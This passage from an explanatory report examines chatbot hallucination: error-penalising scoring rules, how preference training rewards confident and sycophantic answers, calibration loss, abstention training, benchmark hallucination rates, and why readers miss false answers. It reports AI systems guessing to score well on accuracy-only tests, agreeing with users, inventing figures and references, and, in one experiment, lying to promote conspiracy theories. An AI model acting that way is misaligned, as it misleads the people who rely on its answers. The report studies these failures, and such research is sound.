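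A leaderboard that shows only accuracy would put o4-mini, the older model, two percentage points ahead. But o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers, and it got 24% of the questions it attempted right, compared with 46% for the newer model. Subtracting even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

Kalai and colleagues later repeated the comparison and added a version that told both models to make their best guess. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, while its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8% and its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Its accuracy was now higher than o4-mini's 20.2%, so the older model had led only because it guessed more. Abstaining had prevented about ten GPT-5-mini errors for every correct answer lost.

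### Making a wrong answer cost something

The remedy that OpenAI proposed in 2025 is to announce a confidence threshold, t, in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering raises the expected score when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, or p − pt > t − pt. The pt terms cancel, leaving p > t. A model therefore maximizes its expected score by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds the announced threshold.

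| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A model that is 80% sure should answer at the first three settings and abstain at the last. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2. With that penalty, answering would already pay at 67% confidence.)

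Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that the American SAT once used. The new part is stating the penalty in the question, on the tests where developers already compete. Stating it lets a single model do best at every penalty level, because the model can guess when wrong answers lose no points and decline to answer when they lose many. Without that information, a model that guesses often does best under some penalties and a more cautious one under others.

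Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice, compares the two answers, and abstains if they disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but cut Gemini's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would drop it. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and helped the other three models too.

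The models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than a program that always printed "I don't know" would have done.

As Kalai and colleagues concede, users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot something. The rule also works only if the model's confidence is a fair guide to whether it is right, and post-training tends to make it a worse guide.

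### What human raters reward

Much post-training relies on people's ratings. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which ones the raters prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A rater who has never heard of Marta can't tell whether "14 March" is right, but can see that it answers the question.

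*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that people were less likely to notice errors in assertive answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that raters marked down hedging but didn't favor emphatic phrasing, which was slightly more common in the answers they rejected. The reward model in that study scored plain, unhedged statements, the form most hallucinations take, highest, with an average of 4.03 compared with 0.82 for emphatic ones.

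*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) isolated the effect by attaching different confidence scores to identical answers. The reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the versions with higher confidence scores, even when raters had rejected the answer. All three studies tested older models, so they show how the bias can arise but not how strong it is today.

Raters may also prefer to hear what they already believe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests that this preference may cause sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a sycophantic model's confidence depends on the user's opinion instead of how likely the answer is to be right. If a pupil writes "Marta was born in June, wasn't she?", such a model may say yes to agree with the pupil.

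### What post-training does to calibration

OpenAI's GPT-4 chart showed calibration getting worse after post-training, but it covered only one model answering multiple-choice questions. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the pretrained and post-trained versions of five open models on 22,267 factual questions. It measured a model's confidence as the average probability of the tokens in its answer.

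By their counts, when a pretrained model assigned at least 95% confidence to an answer, the answer was right 96% or 97% of the time. For the post-trained versions, such answers were right only 74% to 89% of the time. Wrong answers at that confidence became 10 to 35 times as common. In Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, their number rose from 50 to 1,768.

Post-trained models make more confident errors than their pretrained versions, both because their parameters have changed and because people question them in a chat format. When Huang and colleagues removed the chat format from three models, confident errors fell by 47% to 83% but were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the pretrained versions. Huang and colleagues blame mainly the parameter changes, but these figures don't support ranking them above the chat format.

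When the team drew ten more answers to each question, the models also kept repeating the same false answer in 68% of cases. Asking a question twice and comparing the answers, as a safeguard, would miss those errors.

Training on right-or-wrong rewards has a similar effect. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems this way. On a hard competition test, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. It solved more problems, but its overconfidence grew from 0.312 to 0.362 on a scale where zero is ideal. They trace this to the reward, which depends only on how often the model produces a correct solution. The reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on one correct solution to each problem, and the model gets no reward for staying unsure about problems it might get wrong.

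Some kinds of post-training may not do this. The theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts that models will be calibrated when they learn by predicting text, whether in pretraining or from example answers in post-training. It gives no reason to expect calibration after training on rewards or preferences. Consistent with this, *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that further training on example answers restored calibration in a small Qwen model that had already been through reward training. Some evidence also suggests that post-trained models contain information about their uncertainty that their token probabilities don't reflect. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work in which the confidence these models stated in words was better calibrated than their token probabilities.

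Some loss of calibration is desirable. A chatbot that declines to answer about Marta has to depart from the statistics of its training text, and Kalai and colleagues accept that a model which doesn't hallucinate would be poorly calibrated in this sense. The models above are a problem because they moved probability towards particular false answers instead of towards "I don't know".

### Training models to abstain

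Developers can penalize wrong answers in training as well as in tests. *TruthRL* (2025) does this by rewarding an abstention more than an error, and in one comparison it cut hallucinations from 43.5% to 19.4%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

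It is easy to set the reward so that a model learns to abstain every time. If the model gets most of its training questions wrong, abstaining can bring a higher reward than answering, and once it always abstains, training no longer reveals which questions it could have answered. *KARL* (2026) calls this the "abstention trap" and avoids it by matching the reward to what the model can answer. In tests on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, its method had the best balance of correct answers and abstentions among those compared.

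Training with a fixed reward also teaches a model to accept a fixed level of risk, but a user may want a best guess for a pub quiz and no answer about a drug dose if the model is unsure. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained models to use different confidence thresholds for answering. On a difficult maths test, hallucinations fell quickly as the threshold rose, and at a threshold of zero the models were as accurate as ones with ordinary training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to follow a threshold that the user writes in the prompt, and reports that an earlier attempt at this failed to make models behave differently at different thresholds.

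Another option is to have the model answer anyway and state its confidence. Ma and colleagues show mathematically that, for an overconfident model, changes that improve accuracy tend to conflict with changes that improve calibration. Their method therefore has the model write its solution and then a confidence figure, and rewards each separately. Across five sets of maths problems, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.435 to 0.128. Accuracy matched that of ordinary reward training, whereas an earlier method that combined the two goals in one reward was 4.3 points less accurate.

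These results show that models can be trained to abstain. They come mostly from small open models on trivia and maths, so they don't show how well abstaining would carry over to everything people ask a commercial chatbot. Telling a model to be careful is a poor substitute for training, at least for confident errors. Huang and colleagues tried five defenses that don't change the model's parameters, including cautionary prompts and asking the model to correct itself. None removed more than about 8% of the confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the correct answers.

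### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no amount of training can eliminate hallucination. In their formal setting, every input has a correct output, and a model hallucinates whenever its output differs from it. They show that no language model can learn every function a computer could calculate, so any model used as a general problem solver must sometimes be wrong.

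Proofs of this kind use a diagonal argument. If all possible models and all questions are numbered, we can define a "truth" whose answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, whose answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. Because the list includes every possible model, a better design or more training data can't prevent this. Xu and colleagues also conclude that a model can't eliminate its hallucinations by checking its own work, according to *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*.

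The argument proves less than its title suggests, because it defines the correct answers specifically so that the models fail, and does not show how often they fail on questions that people actually ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the formal result but argues that it need not matter in practice.

A bigger problem is the theorem's definition, which counts every mismatch with the correct output as a hallucination, even when a model replies "I don't know" to a question that has an answer. That reply isn't a hallucination in the ordinary sense of a plausible falsehood presented as fact. The theorem shows that no model can answer everything correctly, but it doesn't show that a model must answer. Santosh Vempala, a co-author of OpenAI's paper, said in a 2025 talk that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. The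 two sides' claims are mostly compatible because they are about different things.

A model doesn't need to be very capable to abstain. OpenAI gives the example of a small model with no knowledge of Māori, which can decline every question in Māori. A model with some knowledge of Māori has to estimate its confidence for each question, which is harder.

A model that declines to answer when it is unsure also withholds correct answers. If the post-trained Mistral-7B in Huang and colleagues' study had answered only when its confidence was at least 95%, it would have declined three-quarters of the questions, including 5,125 that it would have answered correctly, and it would still have given 1,366 wrong answers. Larger models face the same trade-off. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a 405-billion-parameter Llama model had the lowest hallucination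 rate on the questions it attempted, but refused 57% of the questions that had answers.

In a ScienceAlert article, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argues that people would quickly abandon ChatGPT if it said "I don't know" to even 30% of queries. He calls that share a conservative estimate based on OpenAI's paper, but the paper gives only a hypothetical example in which 20% of birthdays appear once. He also objects that estimating uncertainty takes extra computing, for instance to generate and compare several answers. This is a real cost for a free service with millions of users, but it is much easier to justify in medicine or finance.

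Nahar and colleagues tested the first objection on 599 American adults, who each rated 18 answers. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with hallucinations, and least with refusals, although they rated the hallucinations as less accurate than the correct answers. A company that trained its model on satisfaction ratings like these would teach it to guess. But occasional refusals lowered average satisfaction only slightly, from 3.38 out of 5 when the chatbot always answered to 3.21 when it declined 2 of the 18 questions and gave a reason. The experiment didn't test whether anyone would stop using the chatbot, and wrong answers had no consequences for the participants.

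People with more at stake may value abstention more. *Learning from AVA* (2026) studied an assistant for policy and development research that declines to answer when it lacks evidence, and participants generally welcomed this for high-stakes work. One participant disagreed, saying they would turn to Google if the assistant kept declining. The company would lose a user, but that user would be better off searching for the answer than accepting an invented one.

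## How often do current models hallucinate?

On 3 September 2026, two organizations published hallucination rates for the same new model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI, its developer, reported 4.2% in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests many developers' models, reported 51% in *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The tests measure different things, and neither figure is the chance that an answer from Astra is wrong. OpenAI's test seems to measure how often the model misleads users about its own abilities, for example by offering to send an email when it can't. Artificial Analysis asks hard factual questions, then leaves the ones the model answers correctly out of the calculation.

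OpenAI's figure also changed during the launch. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) used archived copies of the page to show that the rate dropped from 4.2% to 2% within hours and was back at 4.2% the next day. OpenAI replied that most such results vary by a few percentage points between runs. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI hadn't even published the number of test items, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the change was more than random variation.

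### What AA-Omniscience counts

The 51% comes from a test whose method is public. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without web search. Another language model then grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the rate as

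hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is therefore the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of those it fails to get right. For example, a model with 50% accuracy and an 86% hallucination rate gets 50 out of 100 questions right. Of the other 50, it answers 43 (86%) wrongly and abstains or gives a partial answer on 7. So 43% of all its answers are wrong, half of what a reader might assume from the 86% figure.

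Artificial Analysis has kept this definition since the benchmark launched in November 2025, but it changed the questions in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had made public, then added new ones and corrected ambiguous ones. It warns against directly comparing scores across the two versions. Removing easy questions should affect accuracy more than the hallucination rate, because the hallucination rate excludes questions that a model answers correctly. The new questions could change both.

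### The newest results

On version 1.1, two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, describes Carbon's figure as the rate "on factual questions", which sounds like 4 wrong answers in 100. The true number is at most about 2.3, because the rate covers only the questions Carbon didn't get right. Voss reports that Carbon leads the models that get at least 45% of the questions right, which leaves at most 55 in 100, and 4.2% of 55 is 2.3.

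Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the number of right answers per 100 questions minus the number of wrong ones, so Fable gives about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. Of the 21 questions it didn't get right, it answered about 12 wrongly, so its hallucination rate is about 57%.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong ones |
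|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 50 | 43 | 7 | 86% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | about 12 | about 9 | about 57% | about 13% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | at least 45 | at most 2.3 | at most 53 | 4.2% | at most 5% |

The last column is the most useful for someone who can't spot a false answer, because it comes closest to the chance that a definite answer is wrong. Carbon is safer by that measure, but it may leave far more questions unanswered, so a user who can check answers might prefer Fable.

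A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge either. The third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, and a program that always abstained would score 0%. The net score avoids this problem because such a program would earn no points. It also subtracts one point for each wrong answer, much like the remedy Kalai and colleagues proposed. Artificial Analysis includes the test in its overall ranking of models, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucinations, so developers who want a high ranking now have a reason to train models to abstain.

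Progress over the past year has been fast but uneven. When Artificial Analysis (2025) released its test, it reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. By April 2026, the lowest hallucination rate on its leaderboard was 17%, for Grok 4.20. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol still had a rate of 92% in September. Its successor, Astra, reduced that to 51% while gaining 4 points of accuracy, so it didn't simply abstain more at the expense of right answers. An average for "current models" would be of little use to someone judging the model they are using, because rates vary so widely even among models from the same year.

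### Long conversations, with and without search

AA-Omniscience tests models on single questions, but people often ask a chatbot to explain or expand on its last answer. *HalluHard* (2026) tests models in conversations of several turns that start from 950 questions in law, research, medicine and coding. A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails on either its reference or its content. For example, a model might cite a medical guideline that doesn't exist, or cite a real one for a dose that it never mentions.

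Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models of late 2025, hallucinated in around 60% of cases without web search. Search roughly halved the rate, but it remained above 30%. The sources a chatbot names can be less reliable than its answers. Voss cites an October 2026 study by the marketing firm First Page Sage in which the three lowest-ranked AI platforms got citations wrong more often than they hallucinated overall.

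The hallucination rate in *HalluHard* also depended on the turn's position in the conversation, the model's capacity, its reasoning effort and the type of material. Long conversations create more opportunities for snowballing, in which a model builds on its own earlier mistake.

The gap between this 30% and Gemini's 4% doesn't show how much worse models do in conversation, because the two tests have different denominators and used models about a year apart. Today's best models would probably do better than Opus 4.5 did. Comparing the results with and without search is more informative, because the model and the questions are the same.

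### The error rate of ordinary questions

Neither test estimates how often a chatbot gets homework wrong. Both deliberately use hard questions, because a test that every model passes can't rank them, and Artificial Analysis removes questions that become too easy. Models make few mistakes on topics that appear thousands of times in their training text, such as why leaves are green. A pupil's chatbot may also search the web, which AA-Omniscience doesn't allow. But some schoolwork is much closer to the hard tests. A request for five academic references, or for the history of a village church, requires rarely mentioned details, which models tend to invent.

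Real conversations would be a better basis for estimating how often models hallucinate, provided that the sample is fair. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the model, uses ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. It reports that Astra makes substantially fewer errors on them than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to repeat the error that the user flagged. OpenAI warns that error rates in this test should be much higher than in normal use because it chose conversations with flagged errors. A more important bias here is that users can flag only the errors they notice, so the test leaves out conversations in which nobody noticed that an answer was false.

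The closest estimate of an everyday hallucination rate is for GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model. The news site Aigazine reports its results on thousands of prompts that OpenAI designed to resemble real ChatGPT use, graded by an AI that could search the web. About 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect, and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The second figure is higher mainly because a response contains many claims. If errors were independent, a response with seven or eight claims, each with a 0.8% chance of being wrong, would have about a 6% chance of containing an error.

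The figure per response is more useful to a user, and 5.8% is about one response in 17. At that rate, a pupil who asked 20 questions a week would get roughly one response a week with a major error. This is a rough guide because OpenAI tested its own model, an AI grader can miss errors, and newer models are probably more accurate. The prompts also cover everything people use ChatGPT for, and the results don't separate out schoolwork. A rate of a few percent is therefore a reasonable estimate for ordinary questions, but a guess for homework.

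### What happens to detection when errors become rare

Suppose Ana, the careful reader from the earlier invented example, asks a chatbot 100 questions. As before, she rejects 75% of the false answers and 12.5% of the true ones. The table compares a chatbot that is wrong 20% of the time with one that is wrong 4% of the time.

| | 20% error rate | 4% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| False answers she rejects | 15 | 3 |
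| False answers she accepts | 5 | 1 |
| True answers she rejects | 10 | 12 |
| False answers among those she accepts | 5 of 75 (6.7%) | 1 of 85 (1.2%) |
| False answers among those she rejects | 15 of 25 (60%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |

Ana is much better off with the second chatbot, because she ends up believing one false answer instead of five. But although her skill hasn't changed, four out of five answers she rejects are now true, whereas most of those she rejected from the first chatbot were false. If she looks up every answer she doubts from the second chatbot, she will usually find nothing wrong, and she could easily decide that checking isn't worth the trouble.

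The example assumes that her detection rate stays the same as errors become rarer, but research on visual search suggests that it may fall. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modeled on airport baggage screening. People missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1 image in 100 did. Later experiments by Wolfe's team suggested that when targets were rare, people could still tell them from other objects equally well but were less willing to report one.

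If the same thing happens with chatbot answers, Ana would accept a larger share of both true and false answers as models improve, so her detection rate and false rejection rate would both fall. This is an inference, because looking for a tool in a picture differs from judging a sentence. Wolfe's participants knew that finding the tool was their whole task, while someone reading about photosynthesis wants to learn the subject and may not be looking for errors at all, which could make the effect stronger. The effect could be weaker for a complete novice, because someone who can't recognize false answers would miss them even when looking carefully.

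Readers who stopped checking answers altogether would still usually accept fewer false ones from a better model. If Ana did this, she would accept all 4 of the second chatbot's false answers, compared with the 5 she accepted from the first. Only a reader who had been catching more than 80% of the first chatbot's errors would end up believing more false answers. Heavier use is more likely to erase the benefit. If Ana comes to trust the second chatbot, asks it 200 questions instead of 100 and checks none of the answers, she accepts 8 false ones.

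Court records show that the number of errors people fail to catch can grow while models improve. According to Voss, a public tracker of American court cases with citations made up by AI grew from about 200 entries to 1,598 in the year to June 2026. More lawyers using AI and more judges looking for fake citations could explain the whole increase, so it isn't evidence that lawyers have become less careful.

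Rare errors also make it harder to learn how reliable a chatbot is. People can judge its error rate only from the mistakes they notice or hear about later. At a 4% error rate, Ana would notice 3 of the 4 false answers in every 100. A novice who noticed only 1 might reasonably conclude that the chatbot is right 99% of the time.

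## Why does a false answer look like a true one?

People who can't check a claim against their own knowledge judge it partly by how the speaker presents it. A history teacher listening to a pupil explain the causes of a war will notice whether the pupil speaks fluently and confidently, gives names and dates, puts events in a sensible order, uses the right terms and can say where she read about them. This is hard to do without having studied the war, so the teacher is right to count it as evidence, although a pupil could do it all and still be wrong.

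A birthday that a language model has guessed reads just like one it learned in training. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) surveys the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources, and argues that chatbots present a new kind of problem.

### What the usual cues are worth

A model stays fluent even on subjects where it has no facts, whereas people tend to hesitate when they don't know an answer.

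Technical vocabulary is an unreliable sign of accuracy for a similar reason. "Mitochondria" and "glucose" occur together in many biology texts, so a model can easily combine them in a sentence that gets the chemistry backwards.

Detail may be the most misleading cue, because readers assume that somebody measured an exact figure. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a study he had co-written. The summary reported that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study analysed poems from workshops with two community groups; it didn't look at memory and contains no such figure. Illingworth says that a number like 27% makes "a sentence feel checked", and that he caught the error only because the paper was his. A language model can produce such a number because a percentage is a likely continuation of "boosts memory by", just as a date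 is a likely continuation of "was born on".

References look like proof that somebody has done the reading. The research blog Machine Learning for Science (2026) reports a test in which researchers asked chatbots for ten scientific references at a time. The median score for completeness was 40%, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list in 25 attempts. Some entries had the wrong authors or broken links, and others were papers that don't exist. A reader who knows nothing about the subject can still check references by opening them, which isn't true of the other cues.

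Orderly reasoning is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it should be, because a model's explanation tends to fit whatever answer it has already given, as in snowballing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) offer this tendency as one hypothesis for why models' explanations sound more confident than the models' own probabilities warrant. Their other hypothesis is that human raters prefer long, detailed explanations, and post-training reproduces the preference.

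A confident tone has been a poor guide to accuracy since the early chatbots. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) compared 2,000 ChatGPT answers with human answers to the same questions on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. ChatGPT's answers sounded sure mainly because they left out doubts. They used about 10% fewer tentative words than the human answers and warned less often about risks and side effects, but they used no more words of certainty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer commercial models on a range of tasks and found that their confidence still exceeded their accuracy on average, as people's does.

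### Two answers to one question

Suppose a pupil asks a chatbot when and why Sweden switched to driving on the right. Here are two answers it might give, both written for this example:

> Sweden switched at 6 a.m. on Sunday, 12 June 1966. Voters had backed the change in a 1957 referendum, with about 58% in favour, and parliament approved it in 1961. Neighbouring Norway and Finland already drove on the right, and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left.

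> Sweden switched to driving on the right at 5 a.m. on Sunday, 3 September 1967. Voters had rejected the change in a 1955 referendum, with about 83% against, but parliament approved it in 1963. Neighbouring Norway and Finland already drove on the right, and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left.

The second answer is true. The first gets the date, the referendum and the parliamentary vote wrong, but it is as long as the second, follows the same order and gives just as many exact figures. The date it gives even fell on a Sunday. Its last sentence is correct, so a pupil who knows that Norwegians drive on the right will have some reason to believe the rest.

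If anything, the false answer is easier to believe, because governments more often follow a referendum than override one. The same problem can arise whenever a model fills a gap, because it tends to write what usually happens, and the truth is sometimes unusual. Only the disagreement between the two passages here reveals that something is wrong, and a pupil would not normally see it, because a chatbot shows one answer.

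### How much of the model's doubt reaches the reader

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people can judge answers from the text alone. They recruited 301 adults in the United States and gave each 40 questions that a model had answered. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, at levels from high school to professional exams. A small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

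For each question, the researchers calculated the model's confidence in its answer from its token probabilities. The model then explained its answer, and participants read the explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right, without seeing the model's confidence. The researchers chose questions on which that confidence ranged from near-guessing to near-certainty, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

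One measure was calibration error. The researchers sorted the estimates into bands, such as 80% to 90%, and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right. They averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more estimates. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, participants' confidence was off by about 29 percentage points. On multiple-choice questions, most of the error came from trusting the answers too much. The models were also overconfident on these questions, but much less so.

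Their second measure, which comes closer to measuring detection, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Someone who rated answers at random would score 50%, and someone who always trusted right answers more than wrong ones would score 100%.

| | Model's own confidence | People reading its explanation |
|---|---|---|
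| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o (small version), trivia | 78% | 59% |

The models' probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about which answers were wrong, and very little of it reached the reader.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the explanations. Some began "I am sure", some "I am somewhat sure" and some "I am not sure", and each type came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest version, typically nine words, gave only the answer and the statement of confidence. Participants took the statements seriously and trusted the "not sure" answers least. They also trusted longer explanations more, but the extra length didn't help them tell right from wrong. They scored 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the nine-word versions,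 a difference that the statistics treat as noise. (Both scores are lower than in the first experiment partly because the researchers had assigned "sure" and "not sure" without regard to the model's real confidence. Matching the two improved people's judgement, which makes it a possible remedy.)

The multiple-choice experiments are the clearest evidence that style misleads people who don't know the subject. The participants, mostly novices, chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. Participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly did no better at spotting errors, though self-ratings may not reflect actual knowledge. The models tested are old, and the gap could be larger or smaller today.

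### Good prose can sway people who know better

Lack of knowledge is only part of the explanation. In *Users' perception of chatbot language fluency and hallucination*, a 2026 experiment at Radboud University in the Netherlands, participants had to pass a quiz on *The Lord of the Rings* before reading chatbot conversations that varied in fluency and in whether the answers contained errors. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

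Good prose made up for factual errors, even among people who could have recognised them. Correctness may still have counted, since a chatbot that was both eloquent and right could have scored higher than either of these. An equal rating also doesn't imply that the participants missed the errors. A fan may notice that a chatbot has put a hobbit in the wrong battle and still think the chatbot is good.

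*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* tested error detection more directly, though with an early version of ChatGPT and a very small sample. Twelve participants judged 56 pairs of answers to programming questions, with one answer in each pair by ChatGPT and the other by a human. They failed to identify the incorrect answers 39% of the time, although they could search the web and all had tested at least some code. They could also compare each ChatGPT answer with a human one, which chatbot users usually can't do.

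When the researchers asked what had gone wrong, 7 of the 12 said the explanations had seemed logical and insightful and the answers comprehensive and easy to read. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but the data showed no significant link between expertise in the topic and missing an error. With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a real link.

The same participants identified the machine-written answer 81% of the time, mostly by its formal language, layout and length, but they identified incorrect answers only 61% of the time. The two percentages come from different tasks, but they suggest that style is much better evidence of who wrote an answer than of whether it is right. Participants did rate the human answers as more correct, giving them an average of 4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for ChatGPT's. They still preferred ChatGPT's answer about a third of the time, and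 77% of those answers contained errors.

A false claim can still persuade people over a longer conversation. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It could shift people's beliefs substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the model as more informative when it promoted the conspiracy.

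These were deliberate attempts to persuade, so they probably exaggerate the effect of a hallucination, which isn't designed to persuade anyone. Arguments against the conspiracy also produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections undid the effect of the false arguments. Still, the experiment suggests that readers can't be relied on to notice when a well-argued claim is false.

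### Why easy reading feels like truth

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily a person takes in information. People tend to treat this ease as a sign of truth, usually without noticing. This is often sensible, because a familiar statement is easier to read, and in ordinary life people hear "Paris is the capital of France" far more often than any particular false alternative.

In a classic 1999 study, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" and asked whether each was true. Some statements were in colours that stood out from the background, and others were harder to read. People were somewhat more likely to call the more legible statements true, even though colour had nothing to do with whether they were.

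Few people know where Osorno is, so the participants had little to go on besides the feeling of ease. A reader who knows the answer has less use for that feeling. People can also learn to interpret it differently. In 2007, Christian Unkelbach trained participants on statements where the easy ones were usually false, and told them the right answer each time. Afterwards they were more inclined to judge easy statements false. Chatbot users could in principle learn something similar, but unlike his participants, they seldom find out that an answer was wrong.

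Repeating a statement also makes it easier to process and more believable, but a 2009 study found that this effect depended on mixing repeated statements with new ones. If every statement feels equally easy to process, that ease can't make one more believable than another. The answers in a chat are all about equally polished, so processing fluency may do more to explain why people trust a chatbot over a badly written web page than why they believe one of its answers over another. Fluency would then lower both the detection rate and the false rejection rate.

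Ease of reading can't explain all the results above either. A 115-word explanation takes more effort to read than a nine-word one, yet Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted the longer one more. Readers also seem to treat length and detail as signs of competence, which is a separate habit from mistaking ease for truth. Either habit could explain the Radboud result, since an eloquent chatbot is pleasant to read and sounds knowledgeable.

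### A friendly manner

Unlike books and search engines, chatbots converse with their users. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports on a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, who found that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". The researchers think conversation weakens people's usual assumption that a machine lacks human intuition and judgement. Sundar adds that an answer to the user's exact question seems tailored to them.

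In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and found that a polite chatbot made them less susceptible to its hallucinations. This and the earlier result may both be right, because politeness differs from a conversational style, and trusting a chatbot differs from adopting its answer in a quiz. Together, the results don't support a rule such as "beware of friendly chatbots".

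Readers' existing views and experience may also matter more than how an answer sounds. Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, analysed conversations in which American adults used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about climate. How credible they found ChatGPT depended mainly on individual differences, including whether they accepted the scientific consensus and how familiar they already were with ChatGPT. They also saw answers that were more positive in tone and richer in meaning as more credible. These findings are correlational because the conversations varied naturally, and people who trusted ChatGPT may have asked questions that drew fuller answers. Style should matter more on subjects about which few people have opinions, such as Sweden's traffic laws, than on climate change, where readers' existing opinions also influence their judgement.

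### Can an ordinary reader use the signs that remain?

Style probably carries some information about whether an answer is true, since some of a model's uncertainty could affect its wording. The participants who scored 59% or 60% did slightly better than chance, although some of that may have come from their own knowledge.

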